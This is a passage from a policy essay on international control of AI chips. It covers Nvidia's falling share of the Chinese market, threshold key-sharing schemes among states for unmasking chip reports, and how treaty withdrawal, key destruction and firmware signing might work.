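A state that dislikes the holders can try to avoid the scheme's chips. Farrell and Newman describe how Germany tried to develop wireless technology in response to Britain's dominance in undersea telegraph cables. They also describe how, in the 1970s, European banks and American competitors of what is now Citibank feared becoming dependent on its messaging system, so they built their own, SWIFT. It grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to about 11,000 in 2016, and so became a hub that governments could use. A Chinese alternative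 to an American opening scheme might likewise give Beijing a panopticon of its own.

China is already buying fewer American chips. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). That was 34% of the market. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, which gave it 28% of the market.

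Other estimates put Nvidia's share much lower. In August the research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese designs would take nearly 90% of the market this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). The article also reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese clients in the first half. IDC's count may include older or less powerful models, and IDC doesn't say whether it includes smuggled ones. TrendForce's forecast covers high-end chips for the whole year. The sources agree that Nvidia's share is falling, but how large it is remains unclear.

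Tracking probably explains little of this. Baptista and Pan cite American export controls and Beijing's promotion of domestic chips. They also report that Chinese companies need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *China* (2026), American controls first held up sales of the H200, and by the time Jensen Huang had won relief from Trump, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Huang told shareholders he wasn't sure China would allow any imports.

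The investment firm Bernstein also treated permission to sell as decisive. In January it expected Nvidia to keep 30–35% of the Chinese market in 2026 if H200 sales were allowed and only 8% if they weren't, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. The timing also supports this view, since Nvidia did not require its foreign cloud customers to use tracking software until 30 November 2026, well after the decline began. Fear of future tracking may still have contributed, because Beijing cited American plans for tracking when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025.

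The supply of Chinese chips limits how fast buyers can switch to them. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips this year, but production was expected to fall short of demand and prices had risen by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). ServerNews reported that only 20% of Cambricon's most advanced chips were usable, compared with at least 60% of chips made with a much newer process at TSMC in Taiwan.

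Huawei can't currently meet demand in China, so it presumably has few chips to spare for Malaysia or the Gulf. A host's threat to replace Nvidia with Huawei is therefore not very convincing at present. The threat would become more convincing if SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, achieved its planned fivefold increase in advanced production.

By IDC's figures, a scheme covering every new Nvidia chip would have missed about two-thirds of the accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Adding Huawei's chips would have raised coverage to 62%. These figures count chips, and an Nvidia chip may do more work than its Chinese equivalent, so the share of computing power missed could be smaller. But each Chinese chip that replaces an Nvidia one reduces the share of China's computing power that an American opening key can reveal.

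### When one side's supply grows

Shared control may become harder to maintain if China makes a growing fraction of the world's chips. Suppose a treaty divides ten shares according to chip production, giving the United States five, China two and three neutral states one each. Opening a report takes six shares, so any five can block it. The United States needs only one neutral state to unmask a Chinese chip, while China needs all three to stop it.

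Suppose production then shifts so that the next key gives three shares to the United States and four to China. The United States would now need all three neutrals to unmask a Chinese chip, so a single neutral's refusal would block it. By making more chips, China would have made it easier to keep them masked. The United States would also lose the veto it had under the first key, so it would probably refuse to renew on these terms.

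Equal shares for the two rivals avoid this, but they can't stop the rising side from demanding more once it has less to lose by leaving. Nobody can enforce even a sincere promise not to. As long as most AI chips outside China are Nvidia's, Washington has a reason to seek a long agreement with fixed shares, and Beijing has a reason to prefer a short one.

Aarne and Petrie write that a state able to make its own chips could leave the treaty gradually by producing some without the security mechanism, though the other states would have time to react. They add that no state now has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that states could deliberately keep it that way. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would then help guarantee the treaty, because a state that left would lose supplies from these countries.

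The Match Act would use up part of that guarantee. Its supporters say it would make advanced chips harder for China to develop, and they may well be right for some years. But if China is already cut off from foreign tools, it has less to lose by leaving a treaty and more reason to build the tools itself.

A treaty between rivals could survive a change in chip supply better than export controls, which give Washington leverage only over buyers who want American chips. In a treaty, each side also benefits from seeing what chips the other has. Washington would have more reason to watch China's chips as their number grew, and China would still want to watch America's. Shared control could therefore last as long as each side values seeing the other's chips more than what it could gain from secrecy.

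### What a departing state leaves behind

A state can gain leverage by threatening to leave a treaty. In 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before its three-month notice period ended, after the United States agreed to a joint statement with assurances against the use of force. A chip treaty would also need a notice period, and six months, as in the CTBT, would give the other members more time than the NPT's three to open suspicious reports.

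The remaining states could finish a case only if they can reach the threshold without the departing state. In the seven-share scheme with a threshold of four, the United States and two neutrals could finish a case against China during the notice period. If every opening needed China's share, nobody could open the old reports once China left, so a violator could protect itself by leaving.

The departing state has the opposite worry, because its rivals have years of its reports on file and may still hold enough shares to open them. Replacing the key protects only future reports. To limit the exposure, the treaty could require a new key each month and require all holders to destroy their shares of each key after a year.

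Nobody can prove that a holder has destroyed every copy of its share, but not every holder has to be honest. If any four of the seven shares are gone, the remaining three can't open anything. China would need to destroy its own two and trust two neutrals to destroy theirs. Those four shares could also be destroyed too early, while an investigation is under way. The agreement should therefore require holders to keep a month's shares for longer if a request for one of its reports is pending. The holders could then still open all the other reports from that month too, so the extension should be short.

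Destroying the keys may not protect the reports forever. Anyone who has kept copies of the encrypted reports can wait for computers that can break the encryption, so a state that expects its secrets to matter for decades should insist on encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

The departing state also has to remove the opening key from its chips. If every firmware change needs a rival's signature, the rival could refuse to sign and keep the key in place after the state leaves. The parties could prevent this by jointly signing, at the start, a firmware version without an opening key and leaving it with trustees to release when the notice period ends. If someone stole that version and installed it early, verifiers would notice because the chip's next report would not contain an encrypted identity.
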